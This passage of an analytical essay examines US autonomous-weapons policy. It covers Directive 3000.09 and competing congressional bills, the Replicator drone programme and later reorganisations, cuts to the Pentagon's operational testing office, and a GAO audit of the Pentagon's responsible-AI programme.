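The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It evidently saw no contradiction between building more of these weapons and putting the rules for reviewing them into law.

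The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so turning it into law wouldn't either. Small Wars Journal (2026) therefore overstates what the directive does when it says that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to codify it would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from taking people out of the kill chain. In 2026, three years after Horowitz tried to clear up the confusion, a defence official also described the policy as stricter than it is, telling NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

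The House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive to more kinds of software. Its version would cover AI that helps people plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or decide whether to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and linked it to the Pentagon's use of AI to plan strikes on Iran. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight of such software but expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves.

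Several Democrats proposed stricter limits. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would stop the Pentagon from deploying most fully autonomous weapons. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say on any action by an autonomous weapon and protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo. Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit three uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons.

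The race argument has more force against Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills than against the directive, because they could stop the United States from using some weapons at all. The proposals differ most over a drone that loses its radio link and then searches for tanks:

| Text | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allows it if senior officials approve it twice, or if the Deputy Secretary waives the review |
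| NSPM-11 | Unclear, because nobody can control the drone during the flight |
| Senate committee's version | Unclear, because the drone must allow supervision but may lose its link |
| House committee's version | Adds rules for software that recommends targets to people, not for the drone itself |
| Schiff's bill | Forbids the attack, unless a commander's approval before launch counts as the final say |
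| Gillibrand's bill | Probably forbids it, though the bill allows some fully autonomous weapons |

Showing that China would gain an advantage may not persuade the senators behind the stricter bills. Senator Slotkin's office, in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". On this view, a machine shouldn't make these decisions even if it decides faster or more accurately. Someone who invokes China would need to add to the military argument a moral one, that losing a war would be worse than letting machines kill.

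None of these proposals seems to have become law yet. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the 2027 act when a motion to take it up failed 50–46, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* gives the Iran war as their reason, not autonomous weapons. The House passed its version 216–212 eight days later, and most Democrats opposed it because of the war, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House leaders had also tied the bill to a dispute over identity checks for voters. The act was apparently still unfinished on 22 October, when Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in it.

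### Has the directive held back a weapon?

Trump's memorandum doesn't mention any useful weapon that the directive has kept from American troops, and its complaint about bureaucracy concerns AI in general. Rounds didn't name one to NOTUS either. Such a weapon may still exist, because the Pentagon doesn't disclose which weapons its reviews have approved, refused or delayed.

According to the Pentagon, no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, so the review can't have delayed one during roughly the rule's first seven years. But it could have discouraged companies from developing weapons that would need it. A company might keep a person in control of its drone because a semi-autonomous weapon reaches the army with less paperwork.

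It is hard to prove that the directive has caused restraint, even for Anduril's Altius drones, whose operators approve each target although the software reportedly doesn't need them to. Anduril or its customers may have wanted to avoid a review, or they may not have trusted the software enough to let it decide. According to Just Security, such restraint often comes from technical weaknesses, such as the risk that hackers will take over a weapon or that it will attack something by mistake. If that was the reason here, the company would have made the same choice without the directive.

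Just Security also found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The directive may be blocking such weapons, or engineers may not have finished them. The Belfer Center's estimate that the drones needed to defend Taiwan are at least five years away makes the second explanation more likely. Development is still going ahead. The Pentagon reportedly has a project, Whiplash, to build armed jet skis that could eventually become fully autonomous.

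Horowitz stressed in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, which comes before a formal weapons programme. Engineers can therefore test whether an idea works before seeking the first approval. If a Chinese breakthrough surprised the Pentagon, American laboratories could start researching a response at once.

A slow review does not necessarily delay a weapon. If officials take four months to review a drone before formal development while its designers spend six months fixing its target recognition, the review adds no delay. It would add the full four months only if everything else were ready. The second review, before fielding, is more likely to cause a delay because officials need test results before they can approve the weapon. To blame the directive for a delay, critics would need to know when the weapon was otherwise ready, and the Pentagon rarely publishes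 that.

The Pentagon's own plans for drones suggest that the review of autonomous weapons is not among its most urgent problems. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set deadlines for choosing a commander, creating career paths in robotics and consulting Congress about powers to buy equipment. None of the deadlines it lists concerns the review. This is only weak evidence that the review causes no trouble, because Trump had already ordered a separate update of the directive.

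The review could become a bigger obstacle as software changes faster, because each substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms requires a new review. If a review took three months and developers made a substantial change every two months, troops would always be at least one version behind. An enemy who had learned to fool the old version could keep fooling it until officials approved the next one.

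Critics who want to prevent this have a good argument for reforming the review, especially if China can update its own drones quickly. The Pentagon could hire more reviewers, approve a range of changes in advance, or define a substantial change more precisely. Abolishing the review would save more time, but a faulty update can spread to thousands of drones as quickly as a good one. The time saved might also be small if Horowitz is right that the armed forces will insist on reliable weapons, because commanders would want much of the same testing anyway.

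The waiver notices that Congress now requires could provide some of the missing evidence. If the Pentagon repeatedly waives the review to get weapons to troops in time, Congress will have good reason to think the review causes delays. A year without waivers would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that reviews are quick or that nobody has a weapon ready to submit.

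## What did the China-justified drone programmes deliver?

If Directive 3000.09 holds American weapons back, it should have hindered programmes that promised autonomous drones by a fixed date. The best known is Replicator, which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to make up for China's larger forces and which seems to have missed its deadline. Former officials describe trouble with software, suppliers and late budgets, although one expects questions of human judgment to be among the hardest parts of fielding later drones.

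### Replicator and China's numbers

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, seven months after she approved the revised directive. She promised "multiple thousands" of "attritable autonomous systems" within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. Attritable drones are cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that she aimed to overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass: more ships, more missiles, more people".

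The case for Replicator is about quantity, where the evidence on China is strong. Hicks later wrote a history of the programme, *Move Fast and Scale*, with her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. They add that the Chinese company DJI had nearly cornered the market for small commercial drones. They don't mention any Chinese weapon that chooses its own targets, and their case for Replicator would be just as good if China had none.

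Using large numbers of drones to offset China's production can still make human control harder. General David Berger, who led the US Marine Corps until 2023, discussed Replicator at a think-tank event in August 2025. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he had concluded that China could outproduce the United States, so autonomy became "a way to make yourself bigger than you are". He wanted machines to spread people over a larger area, not to replace them. But if one operator has to run thirty drones, each drone gets much less of the operator's attention.

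*Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster computers and better links between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially in swarms. China's numbers could therefore lead the United States to automate its weapons even if China never automated its own.

Hicks presented Replicator as consistent with Pentagon policy. According to the Department of Defense, she cited its updated rules on the responsible use of autonomous weapons when describing its progress. In December 2024 she called Replicator "a pathfinder" for "responsible autonomy". These general assurances don't show whether any particular drone went through the senior review. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was reviewing any fully autonomous weapon at the time.

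Some of the drones the Pentagon is known to have bought, such as the Switchblade 600 and some scout drones, would not have needed that review. The Altius-600 may have needed it, because Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission autonomously.

Michael Horowitz, whose office was responsible for the directive, also advised Hicks on whether the technology was ready. Hicks and Sherman say his team's analysis helped set the goal of multiple thousands of drones. Horowitz evidently didn't think the directive made the goal unachievable.

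### What had arrived by August 2025

The first drones reached troops in May 2024. T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the drone part of Replicator until June 2025, told the Brookings audience that the Pentagon had delivered "hundreds" by then and had ordered thousands more. Replicator's goal of "multiple thousands" must mean at least 2,000, so the programme was less than halfway there with about two months left.

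Hicks and Sherman write that the programme was on track when they left the Pentagon in January 2025, but that they can't say whether it met the deadline. They also cite a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon had moved the work to a new group, partly because of delays. The public count may be too low because the Pentagon still keeps some of the drones secret, but nobody has published evidence that thousands arrived on time.

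Allen considers Replicator a success because it gave drones to units that had almost none. He described an Army commander who took over a brigade with no modern drones and received Switchblades and scout drones through the programme. In exercises, the commander found they were among the brigade's most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what the Pentagon still needed to fix. Allen thinks ground forces probably need about ten times what Replicator delivered.

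He expects its most important effects to be at sea, where it helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats from new suppliers and develop software for them to work together. He forecast that deliveries still to come should give the Navy what is probably the world's largest fleet of such boats by the late 2020s.

### Budgets, software and batteries

Replicator was supposed to cost about $1 billion over two years, and Hicks had planned to fund it through the regular budget process. But Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and did not pass one for 2025, which left the Pentagon on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes both the amounts and the purposes of spending. Officials had to find money in programmes that were underspending and ask Congress to let them move it. In July 2025, weeks before the deadline, Congress provided $500 million that appears to have filled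 the gap.

Software caused problems that the planners hadn't foreseen. Aditi Kumar was the second-ranking official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator. She told the Brookings audience that she had first concentrated on getting more machines, but that software turned out to be the real challenge. Thousands of drones are little help to a commander who can't direct them, and Kumar said the technology becomes much more complex above about 30 drones. Before engineers could develop the software, Allen's team spent about six months just collecting data that different parts of the Pentagon held separately.

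Price also limited how many drones Replicator could buy. Kumar wanted American attack drones to cost between $10,000 and $50,000 each, instead of $150,000 to $200,000. Replicator's whole budget would have bought 5,000 drones at $200,000 each or 20,000 at $50,000, with nothing left for software or boats. Lower prices would therefore have increased the total more than a faster review of each design.

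AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, reported that high winds and wildfires in southern California had shut down some of its manufacturing and deliveries in early 2025. Hicks and Sherman mention this as a possible factor in the shortfall but don't claim it explains it, since several other companies also had contracts. Kumar thought even Replicator's targets were too small to show how supply chains would cope with orders for hundreds of thousands of drones.

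None of these accounts attributes a late delivery to the directive or the senior review. But when Kumar was asked whether several more ambitious uses of drones were achievable within five to ten years, she said that all were technically feasible but that the constraints would be more organisational and human. These included testing, fielding, working through "the autonomy policy directive" and deciding where human judgment is appropriate. She said sorting all of this out was "probably the longest pole in the tent", meaning the part that would take longest.

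Her answer is the best evidence here that the directive could slow American weapons, because she had spent more than a year trying to field drones quickly. But she was making a prediction about later systems, not explaining Replicator's delays. She also combined the directive with work that engineers would have to do without it. For example, an army that has never used a swarm must find out what its operators can supervise, whatever the policy requires.

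### The drone dominance memo

Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), which he signed on 10 July, that "our adversaries collectively produce millions of cheap drones each year" while the previous administration had "deployed red tape". The memo doesn't name China or give a figure for any one country. Its other main evidence is from Ukraine, where Hegseth said drones had caused most of that year's casualties. He still gave priority to American units in the Indo-Pacific, the region where they would fight China.

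Nowhere does he claim that rivals have more autonomous weapons. He says they have a head start in small drones, and his remedy is mostly to let lower-ranking officers make decisions that used to go through the Pentagon's central offices. For drones of up to about 25 kilograms, the memo makes these changes:

- Colonels and Navy captains can approve drones for use, buy them, test them and train with them.
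- The first general, admiral or equivalent civilian in the chain of command can approve large purchases of American drones after testing.
- The boards that decide whether troops can put weapons on a small drone must answer within 30 days.
- Officials should certify batteries within a week.
- Small drones no longer need the usual airworthiness approval, with few exceptions.

Hegseth also cancelled two Pentagon policies from 2021 and 2022 on buying and operating small drones. The first implemented a law against military use of Chinese-made drones and parts, which Congress had passed because it feared they could be used for spying. Some of the red tape therefore came from competition with China. Hegseth couldn't cancel the law itself, and the memo still requires commanders to obey it.

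The memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment. Its only provision specifically about autonomous drones lets colonels and Navy captains test small, non-lethal ones in controlled conditions. A colonel who wants to field a drone that hunts tanks by itself still needs approval from senior officials. The memo tells the armed services to change or delete any of their own policies that over-regulate small drones, but the directive is a department-wide policy.

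Two passages in the memo could still cause conflict. Hegseth wrote that "lethality will not be hindered by self-imposed restrictions", and an impatient officer might count the directive among those restrictions. He also wants engineers to retrain drone software every night with data from the day's flights, and to install updates within hours. He doesn't explain whether retraining an approved autonomous weapon overnight would count as a substantial change, which would require another review.

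Hegseth set the end of 2026 as the deadline for giving every squad cheap, expendable drones. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the request to manufacturers that followed. The Pentagon has not received that many drones, which would be over 300 times the "hundreds" that Allen said Replicator had delivered by June 2025. Buying them depends on factories and money, and they could all be remotely piloted.

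### From a small group to a new command

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, took over Replicator in 2025. The Pentagon requested about $55 billion for the group in the 2027 budget, roughly a hundred times Replicator's planned annual cost. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported an overall request of $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times the previous level. It is unclear how much of this Congress has granted, so these sums don't show how much was spent or how many drones were delivered.

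On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put the group under a new manager for uncrewed systems, who reports to the Deputy Secretary. He did so in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), an order from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it he repeats the claim that adversaries make millions of uncrewed systems a year and admits that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". Again, he doesn't name China or claim that a rival's weapons choose their own targets.

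The order could affect human control indirectly. The under secretary for policy keeps the lead on autonomy policy but must coordinate every policy on uncrewed systems with the new manager. Trump had ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 about three weeks earlier. The manager, whose main job is to field drones quickly, therefore gained a formal chance to comment on the directive's rules for reviewing them. The post doesn't only create pressure for speed, because the manager can also stop a drone from being fielded.

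Three months later Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be led by a four-star general or admiral and have some of the powers of a separate armed service. He justified it mainly by the war in Ukraine. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying the lesson of that war was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". He wanted troops, engineers and companies to work together and change their drones quickly. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the command as a remedy for a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

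A memo of 30 November set the latest deadlines. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should be able to begin operations by 1 October 2027. Fully establishing the command requires legislation, and officials are to discuss with Congress the powers they want by the end of December 2026. Vincent reports that, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones used against it.

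Cheap drones can destroy far more expensive equipment, which is a good reason to buy them in large numbers. If a $50,000 drone has a one-in-ten chance of sinking a $20 million landing craft, the attacker spends an average of $500,000 on drones for each craft sunk, whether a person or a program picks the target. Autonomy would improve this ratio only if it raised the chance of a hit or saved enough on crews and radio links to cover its own cost.

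Allen said in 2025 that a chip good enough for software to recognise a weak point on a tank would add about $1,000 to the cost of a small $1,000 drone. He expected the price to fall quickly, and thought that within two years drones would almost always be able to hit a tank's tracks. He also expected a commander's decision to send drones after a tank to become more important, because AI copes badly with situations unlike its training data.

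If the new command opens on time, it will be the fourth arrangement for managing this work in just over four years. A single headquarters may well solve problems Replicator's managers had in getting separate offices to cooperate. But each reorganisation takes up time that officials could spend on deliveries, and none shortens the senior review.

### Would faster delivery deter an attack on Taiwan?

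Officials want drones quickly because they think China's leaders might decide against invading Taiwan if they expected to lose too many ships. The United States can't build enough large ships or train enough sailors in a few years to match China's numbers, but it might be able to buy thousands of drones in that time. Hicks wanted to deliver weapons "at the volume and velocity required to deter aggression", Breaking Defense reported. She also argued that cheap drones help a determined defender stop a larger attacker, according to the Department of Defense. Taiwan's defenders would only need to stop enough of the invading army from crossing the Taiwan Strait and landing.

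Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, has talked of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones if China invades. At Brookings, however, Michael O'Hanlon recalled Paparo warning against relying too much on short-range drones, because his forces have to operate across a region about 8,000 miles wide. A drone with a 20-mile range can't help unless it is already close to the fighting, and China would try to stop the ships and aircraft carrying it there.

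Drones also compete with other weapons for money. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired a House subcommittee's hearing on Replicator in October 2023, warned the Pentagon not to pay for Replicator by cutting long-range anti-ship missiles. A missile that can sink a large ship from hundreds of miles away may do more to deter an invasion than many small drones. Hicks assured him that she would not make that trade, and she and Sherman say they took the money from less important accounts.

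A weapon can deter China only if Chinese leaders know about it and believe it works. Hicks published Replicator's purpose and timetable but kept most of the details secret so that the PLA couldn't prepare. This was a reasonable compromise, but it made the public promise of thousands of drones especially important, and missing the deadline could have weakened the message. Chinese state television devoted programmes to Replicator, one of them with a hologram of Hicks, and some Chinese commentary called the plan a fantasy. The coverage is evidence that China noticed, but we can't tell from propaganda whether Chinese military planners became more cautious.

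Allen thinks the American armed forces haven't yet accepted the strategy behind the argument. Ukraine has used large numbers of drones to keep Russia out of parts of the air, land and sea. According to Allen, almost nobody in the American military sees this kind of denial as their main job, because they expect to win control of an area and use it themselves. He thinks the case for putting denial first is still unproven. If he is right, a large drone purchase could leave units with weapons that don't fit their plans.

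The directive matters most to this case when China jams the drones, because an American force built around cheap drones may then need some that find ships by themselves. A long senior review of those drones could weaken deterrence. Ships would still be easier to identify than tanks in a town, although the software would have to distinguish an invasion fleet from fishing boats and ferries.

The force would also need a steady supply of replacement drones once fighting began. Allen said that China and Malaysia process almost all of most critical minerals, including those that American suppliers need for drone batteries. China could try to cut off those supplies before or during a war, when the United States would be using up drones fastest. Berger mentioned government discussions about what to do with rare earth minerals in the United States, and the development of new kinds of battery, neither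 of which requires changing the rules on human judgment.

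## Does less operational testing put working weapons in the field sooner?

Six weeks before Hegseth told the armed forces to buy drones faster, he cut back the Pentagon office that checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. Speed was one of his reasons. But less testing helps troops only if the tests were delaying the weapons and the weapons work when they arrive.

### The test office

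The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each run their own operational tests, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) supervises them. Its staff approve test plans, watch the tests and report the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, generally before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. They judge whether a weapon is effective, meaning that typical troops can accomplish their mission with it, and whether it is suitable, which covers qualities such as reliability and safety. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) sets out these duties. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

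According to *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*, the Pentagon's operational testing office cannot cancel a weapon. It has influence because its staff can report their findings to Congress and don't work for the people who build and buy weapons.

Congress created the office in 1983. The Senate voted 91–5 for it after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from several members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* also cites the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier that couldn't carry as many soldiers as the Army required. Managers who have to deliver a weapon on time and on budget have a reason to test it gently. GAO notes that they may see cutting or postponing tests as a way to make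 up for delays elsewhere.

### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. At the time, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel worked there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth also ended the contracts of between 100 and 200 outside specialists, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The office has since regained some posts, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. It had 126 before the order, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though many were apparently vacant.

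Hegseth said in the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best weapons quickly. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year. He didn't name a weapon that the office had delayed or mention China. The Pentagon's press release referred to "our decisive advantage", which is slightly closer to a race argument, but the passage that reporters quoted didn't name a rival either. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, suggested that another motive was to field Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, very quickly.

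Hegseth later made the race argument more openly. In November 2025 he told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept a greater chance of buying a flawed weapon so that troops were less likely to fight without one. In January 2026 he said at SpaceX that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future". He thought the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting AI to do what people intend), according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He doesn't name China in either quotation, although it is the rival American officials most often have in mind.

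The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some of the others had finished their tests or merged, and the Pentagon had cancelled some. But the office's remaining staff told GAO that the cuts left them with more programmes each, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They pointed to a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, the main reason for wanting drones that choose their own targets. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the Army's new rifle was among the weapons that lost the office's oversight. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that favours strict testing.)

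GAO did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. But it finished its audit only about a year after the order, and the people most likely to document such a case had lost their jobs.

### The budget

The office spent $348.7 million in 2025 and received $336.1 million for 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The Pentagon requested $112.4 million for 2027, two-thirds less than in 2026. Even that cut would save about $236 million compared with 2025, less than Hegseth promised.

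Congress has resisted by requiring, in the 2026 defence act, that the Secretary of Defense request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The members who wrote to Hegseth say he hasn't done so. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) reports a 34–27 vote in June for the House's 2027 spending bill, and the Senate's committee has since explained its own version. No final law appears to have passed yet, so the office's 2027 budget is unsettled. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee also wants the office to make sure autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Under the Pentagon's request, the office would have to do this extra work with a third of its current funding.

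### The case for testing less

Many officers who buy weapons complain that the office is too cautious, gets involved too late and takes too long to report. Frank Kendall, who once ran the Pentagon's weapons buying, called it "value-added" but also "burdensome". He thought scaling it back might make sense because its scope had grown over the years.

Software makes the complaint more serious. Engineers in Ukraine update drones so often that a version might no longer work by the end of a three-month test. Delay can also undermine deterrence, since even an excellent drone that arrives in June would be too late to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in March.

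Suppose a new drone needs a four-month test, and there is a one-in-four chance that a flaw makes it useless in combat. If the chance of war in those four months is 2%, there is a 1.5% chance that skipping the test gives troops a working drone in a war they would otherwise have started without it. If the chance of war over the next five years is 20%, and nobody would find the flaw without the test, there is a 5% chance that skipping it sends them to war with a useless drone, so the test is worth the wait. But if the chance of war during the four months were 20%, the chance that skipping the test helps would rise to 15%, and it would be better to field the drone at once.

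The argument for skipping tests is strongest when war is close. Even then, the Pentagon could give troops the first drones while testing others from the same batch, as long as a faulty drone would only crash and not attack its own side.

### How much delay tests cause

GAO's 2015 study is the best evidence on whether the office delays weapons. Of the 454 programmes the office oversaw between 2010 and 2014, officials from the armed services, who had a motive to complain, named only 42 that had significant disputes with it. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that the office had raised valid concerns in all of them.

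Seven of the ten disputes had limited effects on cost and schedule. The other three, over the F-35 fighter, a new version of the DDG-51 destroyer and the aircraft carrier CVN 78, had considerable effects. The F-35 and destroyer disputes involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. In the carrier dispute, the Navy wanted to keep to its deployment schedule, which could have delayed by several years the tests of how well the ship would survive an attack. A separate study that the Pentagon commissioned in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned costs or delays.

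These studies undermine the claim that the office is a major cause of late weapons, but they are less informative about cheap drones. GAO looked for disputes, so it didn't count the months that an undisputed test takes. A two-month test would double the wait for a drone that a factory can deliver in two months, while adding little to the many years it takes to build an aircraft carrier.

However, the office can't have delayed most of the Pentagon's fastest programmes, because it didn't oversee them. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route for fielding weapons quickly. Some of the office's staff feared that the armed services were using such routes to avoid tests that the law requires.

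Cutting the testing office's staff might delay some weapons. Hegseth couldn't repeal the testing law, so programmes under the office's oversight still need it to approve their test plans, and it has fewer people to review them. After the contractors left, the remaining staff also lost access to their central store of test data for about two months.

### What tests have caught

DOT&E reviewed its own records and found that operational tests repeatedly revealed significant problems that developers' tests had missed or couldn't have shown. The tests also found faults that the developers already knew about but hadn't fixed. For fiscal year 2015, DOT&E counted 75 operational tests of 66 programmes and listed 48 programmes with significant problems in early testing.

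An office that reviews its own work has an interest in finding it valuable, but specific examples also support the case for testing. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* credits disastrous test results with forcing the Army to improve the Bradley's armour and fire protection, and says this saved American lives. Tests don't prevent every failure, though. The Air Force still ended up with the KC-46, a tanker aircraft whose refuelling camera system needed a substantial redesign.

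When a test shows that a weapon doesn't work, the fault causes the delay that follows. Without the test, troops would get the weapon sooner but find the fault themselves, possibly in combat. A fair measure of the time testing wastes would count only delays to weapons that turned out to work.

### Why learning software is harder to test

Software that follows fixed rules can have bugs, but engineers can read the rules to work out where it is likely to fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that software trained on examples is harder to predict, especially when an enemy interferes with it or it encounters unfamiliar data.

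To be 95% confident that a drone picks the wrong target less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 trials without a mistake. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 flights. Testers can reduce the number by concentrating on the most dangerous combinations, but they have to guess which ones those are.

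Retraining adds to the testing, because earlier results may no longer apply. New examples that teach a drone to recognise a truck it used to miss can also make it worse at recognising ambulances. This complicates Hegseth's plan to retrain drone software every night. Computers can run thousands of simulated flights by morning, but the simulation has to resemble the battlefield, and even DARPA's carefully prepared AI pilots flew somewhat differently in a real aircraft than in simulation. Software that hasn't been changed can also become less accurate as enemies change their camouflage or buy new vehicles.

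Swarms are even harder to test because each drone reacts to the others. In a swarm of 30 drones, there are 435 pairs in which one drone might interfere with the other. Thousands of successful flights by one drone can't show whether 30 of them will all dive at the same tank, or whether a false report from one will mislead the rest. Testers have to fly the whole swarm, and one that works with 30 drones may not work with 100.

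Testers also have to include the people who will use the weapon, because testing the software alone would not show whether they trust it too little or too much. In DARPA's air combat programme, expert test pilots who could override the AI often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Operators who trust software too much can also cause accidents, as American Patriot crews did in Iraq in 2003.

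### The audit of responsible AI

In October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which aims to make AI safe and trustworthy. The programme is meant partly to restrain people, but the audit explains that the Pentagon also expects it to speed up the use of AI, because troops adopt tools they trust.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically. NPR reports these answers from the ten officials who responded:

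- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

The survey covered fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and GAO doesn't claim that those it covered are typical. Some projects were also at an early stage. The six teams that identified risks may have been the most careful, since a team that never looks for risks won't find any. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a military that fields software quickly and fixes it later needs someone to notice when it goes wrong.

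The programme was also short of staff. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that runs it, but only three people held them by February 2026, and officials were unlikely to fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that the programme's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of its 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April 2026. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary AI models lacked transparency, so even a well-staffed office might struggle to learn why a model failed.

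The Pentagon agreed to clarify the council's role and address the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR. These gaps make it harder to argue that the Pentagon can safely cut formal tests because other people are checking its AI, though they don't show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

### Would a Chinese lead justify untested weapons?

If China led in autonomous weapons, the United States would have a good reason to hurry, because that lead could make war more likely or make it more dangerous for American troops to fight without such weapons. But American drones would be no less likely to have flaws.

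A lead could justify fielding a drone with low reliability, but commanders still need to know how low it is. If one drone in ten sinks a landing craft, sinking a hundred craft takes about 1,000 drones. If the true figure could be anywhere from one in five to one in fifty, the number needed could be anywhere from 500 to 5,000. A commander who buys too few will run out during the invasion, while buying too many uses money that could have bought missiles or mines.

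The type of failure also matters, because troops can tolerate many drones that crash into the sea but not a few that attack American ships. Even in a hurry, the Pentagon would want to know how often a weapon attacks its own side before relying on it in a crowded strait. Until testers know, the Pentagon could field the same drone with the autonomous mode switched off, which would still give troops a usable weapon when the radio link works.

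China faces the same problem. Its military writers have complained about weak testing standards and a lack of realistic data. If the PLA fields an untested drone first, it will be ahead in deliveries, but neither side will know whether it is ahead in working weapons. If the United States rushed its own drones in the same way, it would be just as unsure whether they work.

### Faster tests

In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The test office's results support this, since it found new problems at a higher rate in early operational tests than in the formal tests before full-rate production. Engineers can also fix a fault more cheaply before the factory has built many units.

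For software, the Federation of American Scientists proposes standard tasks, called benchmarks, that the Pentagon would use to compare AI models before buying them and to recheck them after deployment. Specialists would also attack the models, and the results would be kept in a shared collection. The Federation cites China's progress as a reason to adopt AI quickly, but warns that haste without safeguards could create weaknesses for adversaries to exploit.

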